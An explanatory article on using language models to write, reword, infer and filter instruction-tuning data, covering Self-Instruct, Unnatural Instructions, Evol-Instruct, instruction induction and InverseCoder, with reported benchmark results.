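# Using language models to expand and screen instruction-tuning data

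## What instruction-tuning data is and how models came to write it

Instruction tuning is the fine-tuning of a language model on instructions paired with the responses it should give. It follows pretraining, in which the model processes a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned many facts and styles but treats a request as text to continue. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, shows this with two versions of a small model, Ministral 3. The base version continues writing the request, while the instruction-tuned version answers it. A base model may also respond to a question with more questions because, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, its training text may contain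 lists of them.

Tuning seems to change mostly the form of a model's answers. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (2025) describes work by Lin and colleagues, who compared the probabilities a model gives to each token before and after tuning. Most of the changes were in stylistic tokens such as discourse markers and transitional words, and the factual content came from the untuned model. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) likewise hold in *FineInstructions* that pretraining supplies nearly all the knowledge, and that tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and answer in a certain style. If that is right, the data has to cover many kinds of clearly worded requests and show a good answer to each.

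The two stages have become less distinct since 2022. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), a growing number of mainstream models are trained on instruction data before post-training begins. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that two 600-million-parameter models pretrained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until they had a second stage of training. A model of the same design, pretrained on a wholly synthetic corpus that included instruction following, could do so without a second stage. A current "base model" may therefore already have been trained on many instructions.

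### The format and the loss

A training example has an instruction, usually an input, and a response. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, use this one:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Sort the given list ascendingly. |
| Input | [10, 92, 2, 5, -4, 92, 5, 101] |
| Response | [-4, 2, 5, 5, 10, 92, 92, 101] |

The instruction describes the task, the input is the material it applies to, and the response is the text the model should produce (called the output when the task has an input). The instruction and the optional input together make up the prompt. How a prompt is divided between them is a convention. For example, "Write an essay about school safety" can be a complete instruction, or "school safety" can be the input to the instruction "Write an essay on the given topic."

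Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of the response tokens given the instruction and the input. For a set of *N* examples with instructions *I*, inputs *X* and responses *R*, the standard loss, as Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, define it, is in substance

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|R_i|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|}\log P\left(r_{i,j}\mid I_i, X_i, r_{i,1},\dots,r_{i,j-1}\right)$$

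where |*R*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i* and *r*ᵢ,ⱼ is its *j*-th token. A token to which the model already gave probability 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the inner sum, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds about 4.6, so most of the pressure to change comes from tokens the model did not expect. In the sorting example the model sees the instruction and the unsorted list, but only the tokens of the sorted list count. This can leave out much of a dataset. In the data for Rufus-Air, a model that Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, trained at Amazon, 27.0 billion of 44.5 billion tokens carry any loss.

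The student model learns to reproduce errors in responses, while errors in instructions harm it indirectly, by pairing a possibly good response with the wrong request.

Ignoring the prompt tokens is customary, but it has not been shown to be best. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including the instruction's tokens in the loss as well. Chatterjee and colleagues gave prompt and response tokens separate weights between 0 and 1, and trained 525 models across five base models and three datasets. The customary setting, 0 for the prompt and 1 for the response, never had the best average score in any of the 15 combinations, and the best setting beat it by 6.55% on average. That figure somewhat overstates the advantage, since it compares a single fixed setting with the best of 35, picked after the results were known. In several combinations the gain was under 2%. Wang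 and colleagues, however, found that a prompt weight of zero worked better with their data.

### The cost and narrowness of human-written data

Barolo notes that InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, learned from roughly 13,000 demonstrations by human annotators, while modern systems often train on millions of examples. Writing a demonstration is slow. Wang and colleagues observe that thinking of a new task takes creativity and solving it takes expertise, and that people asked for tasks tend to suggest familiar ones from language-processing research. Patel and colleagues similarly complain that many existing collections hold only a few thousand examples, and that others are academic datasets rewritten as instructions using a small number of templates.

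The price of an example is uncertain. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put a human-labelled example at about $1.30 and a synthetic one at one to two cents. Their examples are preference data, in which a labeller picks the better of two responses. Picking is easier than writing, so $1.30 is probably low for a written demonstration. For expert data, Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, assume $100 an example, a round number chosen for a rough estimate.

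When Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on human and synthetic data, the synthetic data did at least as well at every budget up to $1,000. Human data overtook it on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. It never overtook synthetic data on summarization. The gains from synthetic data leveled off within a few hundred dollars, though. The researchers suspect that the single small generator and single judge soon had little new to add, in which case cheap data is limited more by lack of variety than by budget.

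### Self-Instruct

The Self-Instruct method made model-written instructions common. Wang and colleagues began with a seed set, the small collection of examples from which generation starts. They and their labmates wrote its 175 tasks from scratch, each with one instruction and one worked instance. The base version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote the rest without any instruction tuning.

A base model cannot simply be told to invent tasks, so the prompt relies on its tendency to continue text. The prompt lists eight existing instructions, numbered Task 1 to Task 8, and ends after the label for Task 9. GPT-3 then continues the list. Six of the eight instructions come from the human seeds, and Wang and colleagues added two from earlier rounds of generation for variety.

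GPT-3 next labels each new instruction as a classification task, meaning one with a small set of possible outputs, or a non-classification task. The prompt for this step includes 12 seed instructions that are classification tasks and 19 that are not. For non-classification tasks, GPT-3 then writes an input followed by its output, an order called input-first. This order works poorly for classification because the inputs tend to favor one label. For example, when prompted for examples of grammar-error detection, GPT-3 mostly wrote grammatical sentences. Classification tasks therefore use an output-first order, in which GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to match each one.

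Finally, the pipeline filters out any instruction whose wording is too close to one already in the pool, and any that mentions images, pictures or graphs, which a text model cannot handle. It also removes duplicate instances, instances with the same input but different outputs, outputs that repeat the input, and instructions of implausible length. It then adds the remaining tasks to the pool and repeats the cycle.

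Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, of which 35,878 had no input. None of the filters checked whether an answer was correct, and a manual audit of a sample found faults in nearly half the examples. Wang and colleagues still fine-tuned GPT-3 on the full dataset, for $338.

Self-Instruct then tested the tuned GPT-3 on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language-processing tasks with written instructions. The metric was ROUGE-L, which scores a response from 0 to 100 by the longest sequence of words it shares, in order, with a reference answer. Tuning on the Self-Instruct data raised GPT-3's score from 6.8 to 39.9. The version of InstructGPT trained on private user data and human annotations scored 40.8. GPT-3 tuned on the benchmark's own training tasks scored 49.5, and adding the Self-Instruct data raised that to 51.6.

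These scores are now out of date, and even in 2022 a good part of the 33-point rise probably came from changes in the form of the model's answers. Untuned GPT-3 produced irrelevant, repetitive text and did not stop where it should, which lowers a ROUGE-L score regardless of the model's knowledge. The conference version of the paper, *Self-Instruct* (2023), supports this interpretation. The gain on the benchmark levelled off after a few hundred instructions, but on 252 practical tasks such as email writing, where people rated the answers, it kept growing until about 16,000.

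In an influential experiment from the same paper, Wang and colleagues kept their instructions and inputs, had the best general-purpose model then available write new outputs, and trained GPT-3 again. The resulting model beat the original by 10%. GPT-3 had been both the teacher (the model that writes the data) and the student (the model that trains on it) in the original pipeline, but here the two were different models. Alpaca soon made this separation standard. It used Self-Instruct to generate its queries but took the outputs from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) describes.

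### What recent pipelines do differently

Recent pipelines rely much less on tasks that a model invents from a few seeds. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents about 2.27 million examples for the first stage of tuning an open reasoning model. The instructions come from logs of real conversations, existing collections of mathematics and code, and prompts written around invented personas. Two reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the responses. Unlike Self-Instruct, the pipeline generates up to 16 answers for many coding prompts and runs them against test cases, and it uses programs to check whether responses meet constraints that can be verified automatically.

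The number of teacher models has also grown. Chang and colleagues assembled 9.01 million examples from 17 public datasets without commissioning new human annotation. Several of those datasets already contained responses from other models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, so the student learns from many teachers, none of which the team training it ran.

When no program can check an answer, pipelines often use a judge model, which is a language model prompted or trained to rate or reject examples. *Mimir* (2026) is a small model trained partly on Danish. In the pipelines behind it, Gemma 4 31B writes each example and then audits it in a separate call. Patel and colleagues instead use a small dedicated judge. They turned about 18 million real queries into templates, matched these to existing documents, and produced over a billion pairs.

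### Three ways to start from existing material

Self-Instruct has the model invent a task outright. There are also three ways to make a new instruction from something that already exists.

The model can reword an old instruction. If the rewording leaves the set of correct responses unchanged, it is a paraphrase, and the old response can stay. For example, "Put these numbers in order, smallest first" is a paraphrase of the sorting instruction above. An attempted paraphrase can accidentally change the task, which makes the old response a wrong answer to the new wording. *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* (2026) describes Evol-Instruct as rewriting simple instructions into more complex ones. This changes the task on purpose, so each rewritten instruction needs a new response.

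The model can also infer an instruction from one or more input-output pairs, which is called instruction induction. But several instructions may fit the same pairs. If the only example turns [3, 2, 1] into [1, 2, 3], the task could be to sort the list or to reverse it.

The third way is to start with existing human-written text and generate an instruction that it would answer. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) named this method in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*. They fine-tuned a model on a small seed set, had it write instructions for web documents and select the best resulting pairs, and trained a stronger model on those pairs. Instruction backtranslation and instruction induction are both forms of reverse instruction generation, since both work backwards from an output. Backtranslation is attractive because a person wrote the response. But that person was not answering the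 instruction, so the text may omit part of what was requested or include material that was not.

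## Rewording an instruction without changing the task

Comparing two wordings is a poor way to find out whether one is a paraphrase of the other, so the test has to look at the responses. Write *C*(*I*, *x*) for the set of correct responses to instruction *I* with input *x*. A new instruction *I*′ is a paraphrase of *I* if

$$C(I', x) = C(I, x) \quad \text{for every input } x \text{ that may accompany the instruction}$$

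A reworded instruction must have the same correct responses as the original. Nobody can list every correct response to a request for an essay, so the practical test is to look for a counterexample, a response that a careful reader would accept under one wording and reject under the other.

If rewording an instruction makes additional responses correct, the old response is still valid, but the pair can teach the student a rule that isn't in the instruction. A student trained on "Summarize the article" paired only with one-sentence summaries will tend to answer any request for a summary with one sentence.

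| New wording of "Summarize the article in one sentence" | Effect on the correct responses | The old response |
|---|---|---|
| Give a one-sentence summary of the article | None | Can stay |
| Summarize the article | Longer summaries become correct | Still valid, but teaches an unstated limit |
| Summarize the article in one sentence of at most ten words | Longer sentences become incorrect | Can stay only if it is short enough |
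| Summarize the article in one sentence, then name its weakest argument | A summary alone becomes incorrect | Needs replacing |
| Summarize the plot of a film in one sentence | Almost no overlap | Needs replacing, along with the input |

### Hard cases

Even a published example of rewording can drop a limit on length. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) gave a model two worked examples of how to reword an instruction. One turns a request to summarize an article in a sentence into a short story about a college roommate who asked what the article means, ending "So I recapped it in layman's terms:". This version drops the one-sentence limit and adds a demand for plain language. A plain summary in three sentences would therefore satisfy the new wording but not the original, while the reverse is true of a technical summary in one sentence.

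Rewording can just as easily lose the answer format. A recipe task in the same prompt requires the output SAVORY or SWEET. The model's rewording is a question about whether the dish is savory or sweet, followed by the two permitted labels. Without those labels, "It's a dessert, so it must be sweet" would be a correct response, but a program that checks for the exact label would mark it wrong.

Two questions can also differ by one word and have different answers. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) produced such pairs for GPTInst, a test set in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. They asked GPT-4 to write a new instruction whose correct response could be mistaken for a correct response to the original. GPT-4 changed "What does the phrase 'smaller fish to fry' mean?" to ask about "bigger fish to fry", a common idiom for having more important things to do. It also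 changed "what can you do for me?" to "what can't you do for me?".

GPT-4 sometimes failed to produce the kind of question requested. Given a question about why people feel remorse when they perceive their actions as immoral, it asked why people feel guilt when they believe their behavior is unethical. Some philosophers would distinguish remorse from guilt, but most good answers to one question would also answer the other, so this is close to a paraphrase. The remorse and guilt questions share only about half their words, while the two fish questions share all but one. A filter that compares words would therefore mark the wrong pair as equivalent, and it can also miss a reworded test question in the training data.

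In another pair, the speaker says that at 14 they were twice as old as their sister, and asks how old they are now that the sister is 14. The answer is 21. In GPT-4's version, the speaker was half as old as their brother at 14, and asks how old they are now that the brother is 14. The brother was already 28 back then, so the question no longer makes sense. A small edit can make a sound instruction impossible to answer, and the problem can't be seen from the old response.

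### Rewrites that change the task on purpose

Evol-Instruct, which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2023 with their WizardLM models, uses a model to make an instruction harder. In the sorting example from the previous section, the harder version might ask the student to sort the list, remove duplicates and say how many numbers were removed. The correct response is then [-4, 2, 5, 10, 92, 101] with a count of two, so the old response, a list of eight numbers, is wrong.

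Moving an instruction to a related topic has the same effect. *Building a Family of Data Augmentation Models for Low-cost LLM Fine-tuning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at Alibaba Cloud for both kinds of rewrite. The researchers had two large commercial models, GPT-4 and Alibaba's Qwen-max, rewrite instructions, then fine-tuned 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2 to do the same job more cheaply.

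Yue and colleagues' expansion models write a new instruction of the same task type with different content. For instance, a request to plan a tour of France can lead to one for a road trip along the California coast. Their refinement models add detail. "Create a travel guide for Hangzhou" becomes a request with five numbered requirements, including accommodation for different budgets and the route from the airport. A shorter guide written for the original request would fail several of them. The prompt used to collect refinements requires preserving the user's original intent, but one of its examples changes a request to analyze the structure of a news article into a request to analyze its headline and subtitle.

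To test expansion, Yue and colleagues enlarged two small datasets to six times their size, had Qwen-max answer the new instructions, and tuned Qwen2 models on the result. Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.5 points on elementary mathematics and by 2.3 to 10.4 points on questions about implied meaning. The smaller expansion model did better in three of the four comparisons, so expansion may not need a large model. But they report no score for a Qwen2 model tuned on the original examples alone, so some of the gain may come from those examples or from Qwen-max's answers rather than from the new instructions.

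### How Unnatural Instructions used rewording

Honovich and colleagues built their dataset in two stages, and only the second involves rewording. In the first, they took 15 examples from the training part of Super-NaturalInstructions and divided them into five groups of three. They prompted text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, with one group at a time and left space for a fourth example. They sampled the instructions and inputs with considerable randomness for variety, then generated each output by always choosing the most probable next token, for accuracy. After removing malformed examples and exact duplicates, they had 68,478 core examples.

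The second stage aimed at two rewordings for every core example:

1. The prompt shows the model two instructions, each with an alternative formulation, followed by the instruction to reword. It leaves out the outputs and replaces every actual input with the placeholder {INPUT}.
2. The model writes an alternative that contains {INPUT} wherever the input should go, which may be in the middle of a sentence.
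3. If the alternative lacks the placeholder, copies the original or repeats an earlier alternative, the model tries again. It stops after five failures.
4. A program puts the old input in place of {INPUT} and attaches the old output.

More than 97.5% of the instructions got two valid, distinct rewordings. "Valid" refers to the form, since the procedure doesn't test whether the task is still the same. Any fault in an original output also carries over to every rewording, and a hand audit found some fault in over two fifths of a sample of core examples.

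Some core instructions occur with several inputs, so Honovich and colleagues reused the rewordings across those inputs. If an instruction has two inputs, for example, each of the two examples yields two rewordings. The instruction then has five wordings, including the original, and combining them with both inputs gives ten examples instead of six. This is fairly safe because the model was not given the inputs, so it could not fit a rewording to one of them. Three versions of every core example would make 205,434 examples. The full dataset has 240,670, so at least 35,000 came from reuse, at no extra cost. Honovich and colleagues estimate that the average example cost two cents in the core set and one cent in the expanded set.

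### What the rewordings did for the student

To measure the effect, Honovich and colleagues tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on 64,000 core examples and another on the full set with rewordings.

| Benchmark | Core examples | With rewordings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 held-out tasks | 45.7 | 49.0 | +3.3 |
| BIG-bench Hard, original format | 16.0 | 28.1 | +12.1 |
| BIG-bench Hard, question-answering format | 29.5 | 29.4 | −0.1 |
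| LMentry | 42.0 | 50.7 | +8.7 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 51.9 | 49.3 | −2.6 |

The T0 tasks are worded freely, often with the input inside the sentence. BIG-bench Hard is a set of 23 difficult tasks, and LMentry tests elementary language abilities. All three differ in style from the core examples, which imitate Super-NaturalInstructions because all 15 seeds came from it. Adding other formats raised the scores on these benchmarks and lowered the score on Super-NaturalInstructions. Honovich and colleagues think this is because a student trained only on the core set relies too heavily on that one format, which helps on Super-NaturalInstructions and hurts on other benchmarks.

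The two BIG-bench Hard rows support this explanation. They contain the same tasks, but people added clear instructions by hand to the question-answering version. The rewordings made no difference in that version, while in the original format they brought the student almost up to the level it reached with the clear instructions. The student seems to have become better at working out what to do when the layout is unfamiliar, but no better at the tasks themselves.

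The full set is also almost four times as large as the core set, which could explain part of the gains. Honovich and colleagues still found a benefit on LMentry when they compared training sets of equal size.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment*, compared training with and without reworded instructions on equal amounts of data. For each of 700 tasks, one model trained on 100 inputs with a single instruction, while another trained on ten inputs, each with ten wordings of the instruction. The researchers then gave the models ten wordings of every test task and had GPT-4 judge how often two answers to the same question agreed. Training on rewordings raised agreement for all four models they tried, from 70.9% to 77.5% for Vicuna-7B but only from 75.1% to 75.9% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Overlap with the reference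 answers also rose, including on the original wordings. But with 20 or 30 wordings per task and the same total number of examples, results got worse because each task had too few different inputs.

### How sensitive models are to phrasing

Rewording helps most if the student would otherwise depend on the exact words it trained on, as early instruction-tuned models did. In *Evaluating the Zero-shot Robustness of Instruction-tuned Language Models*, Sun, Shaib and Wallace (2023) asked 36 graduate students in language processing to write instructions for benchmark tasks. Five models with 3 to 13 billion parameters scored 2.2 to 5.6 points lower on average with these instructions than with those from their tuning data. Two versions of Alpaca lost 14 to 16 points on classification with more than two categories, while most models barely changed on multiple-choice knowledge questions. In a further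 test on seven datasets, an 11-billion-parameter model did better with a familiar instruction for the wrong task than with an unfamiliar one for the right task.

The clearest recent experiments come from robotics. A vision-language-action policy takes a camera image and a written command and produces robot movements. Many of these policies are language models trained further on demonstrations. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studied OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter policy, on a simulated benchmark where it had trained on exactly ten commands, one per task. OpenVLA succeeded in 85.6% of 250 episodes with those commands, but its success rate fell to 47.6% when given a single paraphrase of each command.

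Li and colleagues then trained the policy further on the same demonstrations, replacing the ten commands with 210 different phrasings. As a control, they trained another copy for the same number of steps on the original commands.

| Policy | Original command | Paraphrase | New phrasing outside the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 85.6% | 47.6% | 57.6% |
| Further training, original commands | 82.8% | 50.8% | 56.4% |
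| Further training, paraphrases | 81.6% | 83.6% | 83.6% |

The control rules out the extra training as the cause, and the last column shows that the policy had not just memorized 210 sentences. It also still used the command rather than acting on the image alone. When Li and colleagues gave it the command for a different task, it completed the original task in only 2.8% of episodes.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *CoTinyVLA*, found a similar effect in a policy with 0.9 billion parameters. They expanded 40 commands into 800 and used a paraphrase in four out of five training samples. Leaving out the paraphrases lowered performance by 12.3 points on tests with reworded commands but made no difference on six other kinds of disturbance, such as changes in lighting or camera angle.

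The direction of these results should carry over to text models, but the size probably will not. Li and colleagues describe using one fixed string per task as an extreme case of tuning on a single template. An ordinary instruction-tuned model has been trained on many phrasings in pretraining and usually many more in tuning. Even among the robot policies, two stronger ones dropped only 7 and 10 points when the command was paraphrased on the tasks where they depended most on it, compared with 37 for OpenVLA.

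Text-only agents fall somewhere in between. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2026) reworded the goals in ALFWorld, a simulated household that an agent explores by reading descriptions and typing actions. Agents trained on the original templates with reinforcement learning lost 32% to 52% of their success rate. General models without that training lost 21% to 46%, so narrow training cannot be the only cause.

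Most of the loss came from synonyms for objects. The 7-billion-parameter agents could match a synonym to the right object nearly 80% of the time when shown the complete list of object names, yet they usually completed fewer than 20% of the tasks that used synonyms. An agent looking for an "end table" may walk past a "sidetable" because a better match could still be in the next room. A model summarizing an article does not have this problem, which is another reason not to apply these percentages to ordinary instruction tuning. Kim and colleagues also did not train any agent on paraphrases, so their results don't show whether that would help. For text models, the best evidence on whether such training helps is still the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, which found modest gains in models from 2023. A student model that already trains on millions of varied requests may gain less.

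### Whether generated paraphrases keep their meaning

Kim and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash write their paraphrases and a model screen them, then checked 328 of the 6,554 by hand. Three raters from their own research group judged each one separately and agreed unanimously that 289 described the same task as the original. After the researchers settled the 39 split votes, they found that 319 of the 328 (97.3%) kept their meaning. All nine failures came from word choice, such as replacing "egg" with "cackleberry" or "cloth" with "wipe".

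The raters also had a list of the objects in the simulated house, which makes some rewordings easier to accept. "Put a novel in the end table" is narrower than "put a book in sidetable", since a cookbook satisfies only the second. But if every book in the house could pass for a novel, the two commands refer to the same objects. By the definition above, whether a rewording is a paraphrase depends on the inputs it is used with, so a dataset that reuses rewordings with new inputs needs ones that keep the task the same for those inputs too.

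Other checks have had worse results. A member of Li and colleagues' team reviewed 240 robot commands that a judge model had already approved as equivalent, and found that 78 of them, about a third, changed the task. Only one person made these judgments, and excluding the rejected commands did not materially change the measured losses. Zhao and colleagues put the precision of their paraphrases at 93% to 95%, depending on the model that wrote them. The studies used different generators, tasks and raters, so these figures can't be combined into a general error rate. But they suggest that a judge model's approval is weak evidence that a paraphrase preserves the task.

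### A prompt for paraphrasing

Zhao and colleagues' prompt asks for different words with the same meaning, and warns the model not to answer the question it is supposed to reword. A safer version also names the details that tend to disappear:

> Rewrite the instruction below in different words. Every answer that was correct before must still be correct, and no other answer may become correct. Keep all names, numbers, length limits, answer labels and format requirements. Copy {INPUT} exactly once. Do not answer the instruction. If you cannot reword it without changing the task, write NONE.
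>
> Instruction: Decide whether this customer review is positive or negative. Reply with one word, POSITIVE or NEGATIVE. Review: {INPUT}

A good rewording would be "Here is a customer review: {INPUT} Is it positive or negative? Answer only POSITIVE or NEGATIVE." This changes the order and the sentence type but keeps the same choice and the same two labels.

The rewording "Label this customer review POSITIVE, NEGATIVE or NEUTRAL, using one word: {INPUT}" would be faulty because it adds the label NEUTRAL. The correct answer for an enthusiastic review is still POSITIVE, so checking only that example would not reveal the mistake. But for a lukewarm review that the old data labels POSITIVE, the correct answer may now be NEUTRAL. A program can catch this mistake by comparing the labels in the two wordings, and it can check numbers and the placeholder the same way. It would not detect a change from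 "smaller fish" to "bigger fish".

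## Inferring an instruction from inputs and outputs

Many datasets contain inputs and correct outputs but no instruction. A file of customer reviews may have a label beside each review, for example, without a sentence explaining what to label. Instruction induction can supply the missing instruction. Given pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁), …, (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), it looks for a single instruction *I* such that

$$y_k \in C(I, x_k) \quad \text{for } k = 1, \dots, n$$

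where *C*(*I*, *x*) is again the set of correct responses to *I* with input *x*.

A useless instruction can meet this condition. "Write something" fits any pairs because it makes every output correct. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) sets the stricter condition that following the instruction must result in *y*ₖ. For a task with one right answer, *C*(*I*, *x*ₖ) then contains only *y*ₖ. This excludes "Write something" but still allows "Write A for apple and B for banana", which only lists the answers. An inferred instruction therefore has to work on pairs that the model was not given when writing it.

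### The 2022 experiment

Honovich and colleagues tested eight models on 24 tasks, including extracting the first letter of a word, translation, sentiment analysis and finding what several objects have in common. In each prompt, someone has given a friend an instruction and five inputs, and the friend has written an output for each. The prompt lists the five pairs and ends with "The instruction was", which the model completes. Each task had 100 such prompts with different random pairs.

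To score the results, the researchers introduced execution accuracy, which measures whether a model following the inferred instruction reproduces held-out outputs. For *m* held-out pairs,

$$\text{EA}(I) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s\big(M(I, x_j),\, y_j\big)$$

where *M*(*I*, *x*) is the answer of the executing model *M*, and *s* scores that answer against the known output, usually by exact match. The executing model sees the instruction and one new input but no examples. Here *M* was always the largest InstructGPT model.

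| Writer of the instructions | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|
| Largest GPT-3, no instruction tuning | 6.5 |
| Three smaller InstructGPT models | 3.8 to 8.8 |
| Largest InstructGPT | 43.6 |
| People | 66.4 |

The largest InstructGPT reached at least three quarters of the human score on 12 of the 24 tasks. GPT-3 often produced empty instructions such as "Write an output for every input".

People scored only 66.4 partly because the executing model sometimes fails to follow a correct instruction. It can also produce the right output from a wrong one. For plurals, nearly a quarter of InstructGPT's instructions were to add an "s" to each word, yet the executing model answered "lives" when given "life". For antonyms, 60% of the instructions were "Reverse the input". The executing model reversed the letters, though a generous reader might take the instruction to mean reversing the meaning.

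High execution accuracy shows that an instruction gets the right behavior from one model, but not that the instruction is worded correctly. This matters for training data because a student model trained to answer "lives" when told to add an "s" to "life" learns to ignore part of the instruction.

### Many instructions fit the same pairs

*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (2022) calls a task ambiguous when more than one task is consistent with the instructions or labelled examples. Suppose the pairs are:

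- apple → A
- banana → B
- cherry → C

"Give the first letter" fits all three pairs, and so does "Give the next letter of the alphabet" if the inputs come in this order and the letters start at A. Adding the pair avocado → A rules out the second instruction, which would give D. The pair date → D would not have helped to choose between the instructions, because it fits both.

Some ambiguity remains even with the avocado example. InstructGPT's most common instruction for the first-letter task was "Write the first letter of each word", which is correct for every one-word input but gives two letters for "passion fruit". The difference matters only if the dataset will include inputs of more than one word.

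When the examples fit more than one rule, the model's existing biases determine which one it follows. *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023) tested models on examples in which two features predicted the label equally well, as when every positive review is also about the same topic. Attempts to steer a model toward the intended feature worked best when it had no strong bias or was already biased toward that feature. These models were labelling new inputs rather than writing instructions, but the same biases probably influence the instructions a model infers.

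Choosing examples carefully can remove much of the ambiguity. In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) built a text game in which the weapon needed to defeat a guardian depends on the guardian's class and role. Suppose a ranger who is a prophet requires a large red weapon, and a captain who is a chirurgeon requires a short purple one. These two examples don't show whether class determines size, color, both or neither. The game's examples therefore include guardians that differ in only one attribute, and every class and role appears at least once.

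### Too general or too specific

An inferred instruction can fail in two opposite ways. For the single pair apple → A:

| Inferred instruction | Problem |
|---|---|
| Answer a question about the word | Too general, since "5" could also be correct, as the number of letters |
| Write the letter A | Too specific, since it states the answer |
| Write the first letter of the word as a capital | None |

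A student model trained on the general version has to guess an unstated rule. The specific version is harder to detect because the instruction is clear and A is the correct response. A judge model that checks only the response will approve the pair, even though all the student can learn from it is to copy a letter.

### Whether models find the simplest explanation

When several explanations fit, the simplest is often the best guess. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (Sun and Saparov, 2025) tests whether models find it. Sun and Saparov generated small fictional worlds with a hierarchy of invented categories, hid some of the facts, and asked models to propose hypotheses that explain a set of observations. A response counts as weakly correct if it explains every observation, and strongly correct if it matches the simplest set of hypotheses.

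Sun and Saparov also score quality by how many times each hypothesis is used on average. Suppose three hypotheses explain all the observations and each is used three times, so the average is 3. A model might replace "all rodents are mammals" with separate claims about rats and squirrels, and add an unnecessary claim about cats. It then has five hypotheses used ten times in total, an average of 2. Its quality score is the ratio of the two averages, 2/3.

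Every model in the main test scored above 80% on both kinds of accuracy when there was one hidden fact and a single level of categories. With several hidden facts, adding a second level of categories cut accuracy from above 80% to below 50% for all of these models except GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 and o3 were stronger and explained nearly all the observations in simple worlds, but they found the simplest explanation noticeably less often.

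One common error was to offer an observation as its own explanation, much like the instruction "Write the letter A". These puzzles are about facts rather than instructions, so the percentages don't apply directly here, but the results suggest that a model may stop at the first explanation that fits. Choosing the simplest explanation can also lead to the wrong answer, since "add an s" is simpler than the real rule for English plurals.

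### What more recent models can do

For most of the 2022 tasks, a single sentence was a near-perfect instruction. Recent tests are harder, though they leave out the strongest models now available. Zheng and colleagues compared seven people with small and mid-size models, including GPT-5.4-mini. On average, people beat the best model by 13% at acting on the hidden rules and by 30% at stating them, which is the skill instruction induction requires.

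*Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) had models write an instruction from three example questions without answers and a short phrase describing the task. On 23 reasoning tasks, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 84.1% with the phrase alone to 87.9% with its own inferred instruction. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 fell from 62.0% to 59.5%, but reached 65.3% when the model first wrote a strategy for each question and based the instruction on those strategies.

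Testing several candidate instructions also helps. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (Berman, September 2025) describes a system for puzzles in which a few pairs of colored grids share a hidden rule. Grok-4 wrote candidate rules in plain English, and other copies of the model tested each rule's accuracy by following it on the given pairs. The system solved 29.4% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI's second version, a record that newer systems have since beaten.

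### InverseCoder: new instructions for old code

*InverseCoder* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) expands an existing dataset by inferring new instructions from its programs. One program can be the right answer to many requests, and models seem to describe code better than they write it. The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 62.4% of the problems in MBPP+, a set of basic Python exercises. The same model was then asked to describe the correct programs, and GPT-4 could rebuild working code from 74.3% of its descriptions. People could do so for 86.7% of a sample of 30.

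The method starts from about 110,000 instruction-response pairs written by GPT-4 and a model fine-tuned on them.

1. A program extracts the code from each response. It removes the surrounding explanation and keeps only the first block of code, since later blocks usually contain tests or usage examples.
2. The fine-tuned model writes ten instructions for each piece of code. The prompt supplies a random opening such as "Write a", "Design a" or "I want a" to vary the wording.
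3. The same model reads each instruction with the code and judges whether the code is a correct answer. Its score is the probability of YES relative to NO,

$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{YES}}}}{e^{z_{\text{YES}}} + e^{z_{\text{NO}}}}$$

where *z* is the raw score the model gives to each word as the start of its reply.

4. The instruction with the highest *p* stays, which gives 90,363 new pairs. The untuned base model then trains on these for one pass and on the original data for two.

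Wu and colleagues compared the resulting models with ones trained only on the original data. The scores are the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt.

| Base model | HumanEval, original data | HumanEval, with new pairs | MBPP, original data | MBPP, with new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-Python 7B | 72.6 | 76.2 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| CodeLlama-Python 13B | 76.8 | 79.9 | 73.5 | 74.6 |
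| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 77.4 | 79.9 | 77.8 | 78.6 |

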